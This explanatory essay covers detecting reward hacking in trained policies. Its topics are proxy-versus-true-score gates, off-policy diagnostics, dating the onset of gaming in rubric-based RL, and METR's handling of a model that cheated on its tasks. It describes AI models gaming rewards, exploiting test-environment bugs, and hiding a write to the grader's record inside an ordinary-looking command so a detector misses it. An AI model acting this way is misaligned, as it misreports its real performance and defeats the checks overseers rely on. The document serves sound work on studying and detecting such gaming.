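HL5 solved more games than the ancestor or the faithful policy, but it solved them later. Dividing graded truth by the share of games solved gives 0.32 per solved game for HL5 and 0.46 for the ancestor. A developer who tracked only the share of games solved would have recorded an improvement, so the true score has to be detailed enough to capture the delay.

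The evidence that HL5 lowered graded truth is weak. HL5 did worse than the ancestor on 35% of the secret words and better on about 36%. If unsolved games score zero, the standard error of the difference over 200 games is at least 0.02, unless using the same words for both policies reduced it. The fall of 0.038 is then at most about two standard errors. A second run of HL5 gave byte-identical results because it repeated the same random choices, so it confirms that the code is reproducible but adds no independent evidence. The falls for HF and HL3 are several times larger and much less likely to be due to chance.

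An earlier candidate, HL, shows that such a result may not hold up. It exploited the proxy for four turns and passed the second gate with a fall in graded truth of 0.051. The author later discovered that different policies had been playing different secret words, because one random-number generator chose both the words and the guesses. The saved file also lacked the model's weights, so the author had to retrain the policy. On a corrected evaluation with shared words, graded truth changed by −0.002 and +0.002 in two new runs, and the author withdrew the claim.

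The general problem is selection. If a gate wrongly passes a harmless policy 10% of the time, a tester who tries seven harmless candidates has a 52% chance of certifying at least one. The certified candidate's measured effect also tends to overstate its true effect, because a candidate is more likely to pass when chance inflates its measurement. The remedy is to measure the chosen candidate again on fresh data. After HL failed, the recipe was changed to produce a larger effect instead of being repeated until it passed.

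### What the logs could reveal

With a collection of known exploits, the author could test whether a tester can recognise one from another policy's logs, without running it. The method is off-policy evaluation, which estimates a candidate's score by reweighting games that the faithful policy has already played. The weight of a game is

w = ∏ₜ π_candidate(aₜ | sₜ) / π_logged(aₜ | sₜ),

so games that the candidate would have been likelier to play count for more. If the candidate makes very different choices, a handful of games carry nearly all the weight. The effective sample size measures this, as a share of the N logged games:

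ESS = (Σw)² / (N Σw²).

The logs held 2,000 games in which the faithful policy picked a random word 15% of the time, so every word had at least about a 0.1% chance of being picked. The author also counted how many of a candidate's choices were words that had only this minimum chance under the faithful policy.

| Candidate | ESS | Choices at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless variant of the faithful policy | 0.64 | 5% |
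| Sixth GRPO run | 0.48 | 2% |
| Degraded policy, worse on both scores | 0.12 | 12% |
| Improved policy | 0.03 | 1% |
| HL (withdrawn) | 0.00 | 12% |
| HL5 | 0.00 | 15% |
| HF | 0.00 | 15% |
| HF-lite | 0.00 | 16% |

A low effective sample size (ESS) shows that a policy has changed too much to be assessed from the logs, whether the change was good or bad, so it can't identify exploits. The improved policy played far better than the faithful policy, but its ESS still fell below the reliability threshold of 0.05.

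For a fairer test, the author looked for a harmless policy as far from the faithful one as an exploit was, measuring distance by the variance of the weights. No match was possible for HF and HF-lite, because the harmless policy began to play badly before it reached the required distance. For HL5 the author found a match, and it had better graded truth than the faithful policy (0.347 against 0.256). The author then calculated six diagnostics on 20 subsets of the logs. To count as specific to exploits, a diagnostic had to correlate more strongly with the estimated gap between proxy and truth than with the variance, by a margin of 0.15. None of the six did. ESS came closest, with a correlation of 0.44 where it needed 0.50.

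With only 20 subsets, a correlation of this size has a sampling error of nearly 0.2, so the near miss is weak evidence either way. The match between HL5 and the control is also doubtful. If m is the average weight and v the variance, ESS equals m²/(m² + v). HL5 had a lower ESS than the control in every subset even though its variance was no higher overall, so its average weight must have been lower. In theory the average is 1 for every candidate, and a lower figure means the logs contain too few of the games HL5 typically plays. HL5 was therefore farther from the faithful policy than its variance suggested, and probably farther than the control was.

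The share of choices at the minimum remained a possible signal, since it was at most 5% for the harmless policies and at least 15% for the certified exploits. The author proposes using it to decide which candidates to test directly first, but warns that it could fail for an exploit that uses words plausible under the faithful policy, or for a good policy that makes unusual choices. The author built neither. All the exploits also imitated programs that pursued the same proxy, so the signal may reflect those programs' word choices. HL is harder to classify because its share was 12%, between the two groups, and it showed no measurable loss of graded truth. It fails the second gate, but it counts as gaming under the broader definition used here because it raised the proxy without raising the true score.

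### Dating the start of gaming

Tests of a finished policy also can't show when gaming began. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created training runs with a known flaw in the reward. They used rubric-based training, in which a language model scores each response against written criteria. They added 0.5 to that score whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and tracked the original "clean" score separately. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each of four features on each of two datasets, one of general instructions and one of health questions. Six of the eight runs produced gaming.

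The researchers dated the onset to the first step where the average gap between the proxy and the clean score met one threshold and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature met another. Twelve combinations of thresholds gave a range of onset steps, and they used the most common one as the reference. They then gave several detectors the prompts, responses and proxy scores, but not the clean score. The best detector was an agent that could compare different stages of training and run its own analyses. A simpler monitor read the model's reasoning at 16 fixed steps.

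| Dataset and feature | Reference onset (range) | Agent | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | No alert |
| Health, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | No alert |
| Health, friendly tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | No alert |

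The agent's dates were off by 20 steps on average across six test runs, all of which contained gaming. The comparison excludes the two runs without gaming, so it doesn't measure false alarms. A detector can also find the right date for the wrong reason. With a different language model, the agent dated the self-praise on health questions to within one step but attributed it to a formatting template.

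Another limitation is that the definition of onset does not require the clean score to stop improving. Both of its conditions measure how far the feature has spread, because the gap is 0.5 times the share of responses with the feature, so a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of responses have it. Wang, Hao and colleagues do report that the clean score levelled off or fell once gaming had set in.

Features that accompanied good answers early in training tended to spread sooner. Across the six runs, the rank correlation between the strength of this early association and the time the feature began to spread was about −0.83. Six runs is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because training reinforces a feature along with the good work it accompanies. A tester would also find it hardest to tell the feature from the good work while the two occur together.

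These runs also show that a second score may not be independent enough. On a strict instruction-following test, the model that learned to praise itself scored 23.7, against 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, it scored higher than the other model (10.5 against 8.5). Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the evaluator shares some of the preferences the model had learned to exploit.

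### Three estimates for one model

Evaluators who detect gaming must still decide how to score it. METR faced this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half of the time. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy, and it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

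| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting cheating as failure gives the model no credit for tasks it might have completed honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for tasks it might not have been able to do. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the general trend.

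### Training against the detector

If a developer adds a detector to the reward, training can produce exploits that the detector misses. Suppose a detector in the running example flags any command that openly writes to the grader's record, and each flag reduces the reward by 1. On a hard question, the open exploit now earns −0.15 instead of 0.85, so training removes it. A version that hides the same change inside an ordinary-looking command still earns 0.85, the same as honest work. If training settles on that version, the detector flags nothing, just as it would for an honest policy.

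Using a detector to choose between finished policies has the same effect in a milder form. Suppose ten of 20 policies are honest, the other ten are exploits, and the detector catches eight of the exploits. Discarding those eight reduces the share of exploits from 50% to 17%, but the detector misses the two that remain, so running it again won't find them. A participant in the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* worries about developers who do this by hand, adjusting the training until a model stops mentioning that it is being evaluated.

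METR regards it as a good sign that OpenAI did not train GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning, because this reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions. The misbehaviour METR and OpenAI found was fairly overt. If a future model showed much less of it, METR could become more concerned, since the model might have learned to evade detection.
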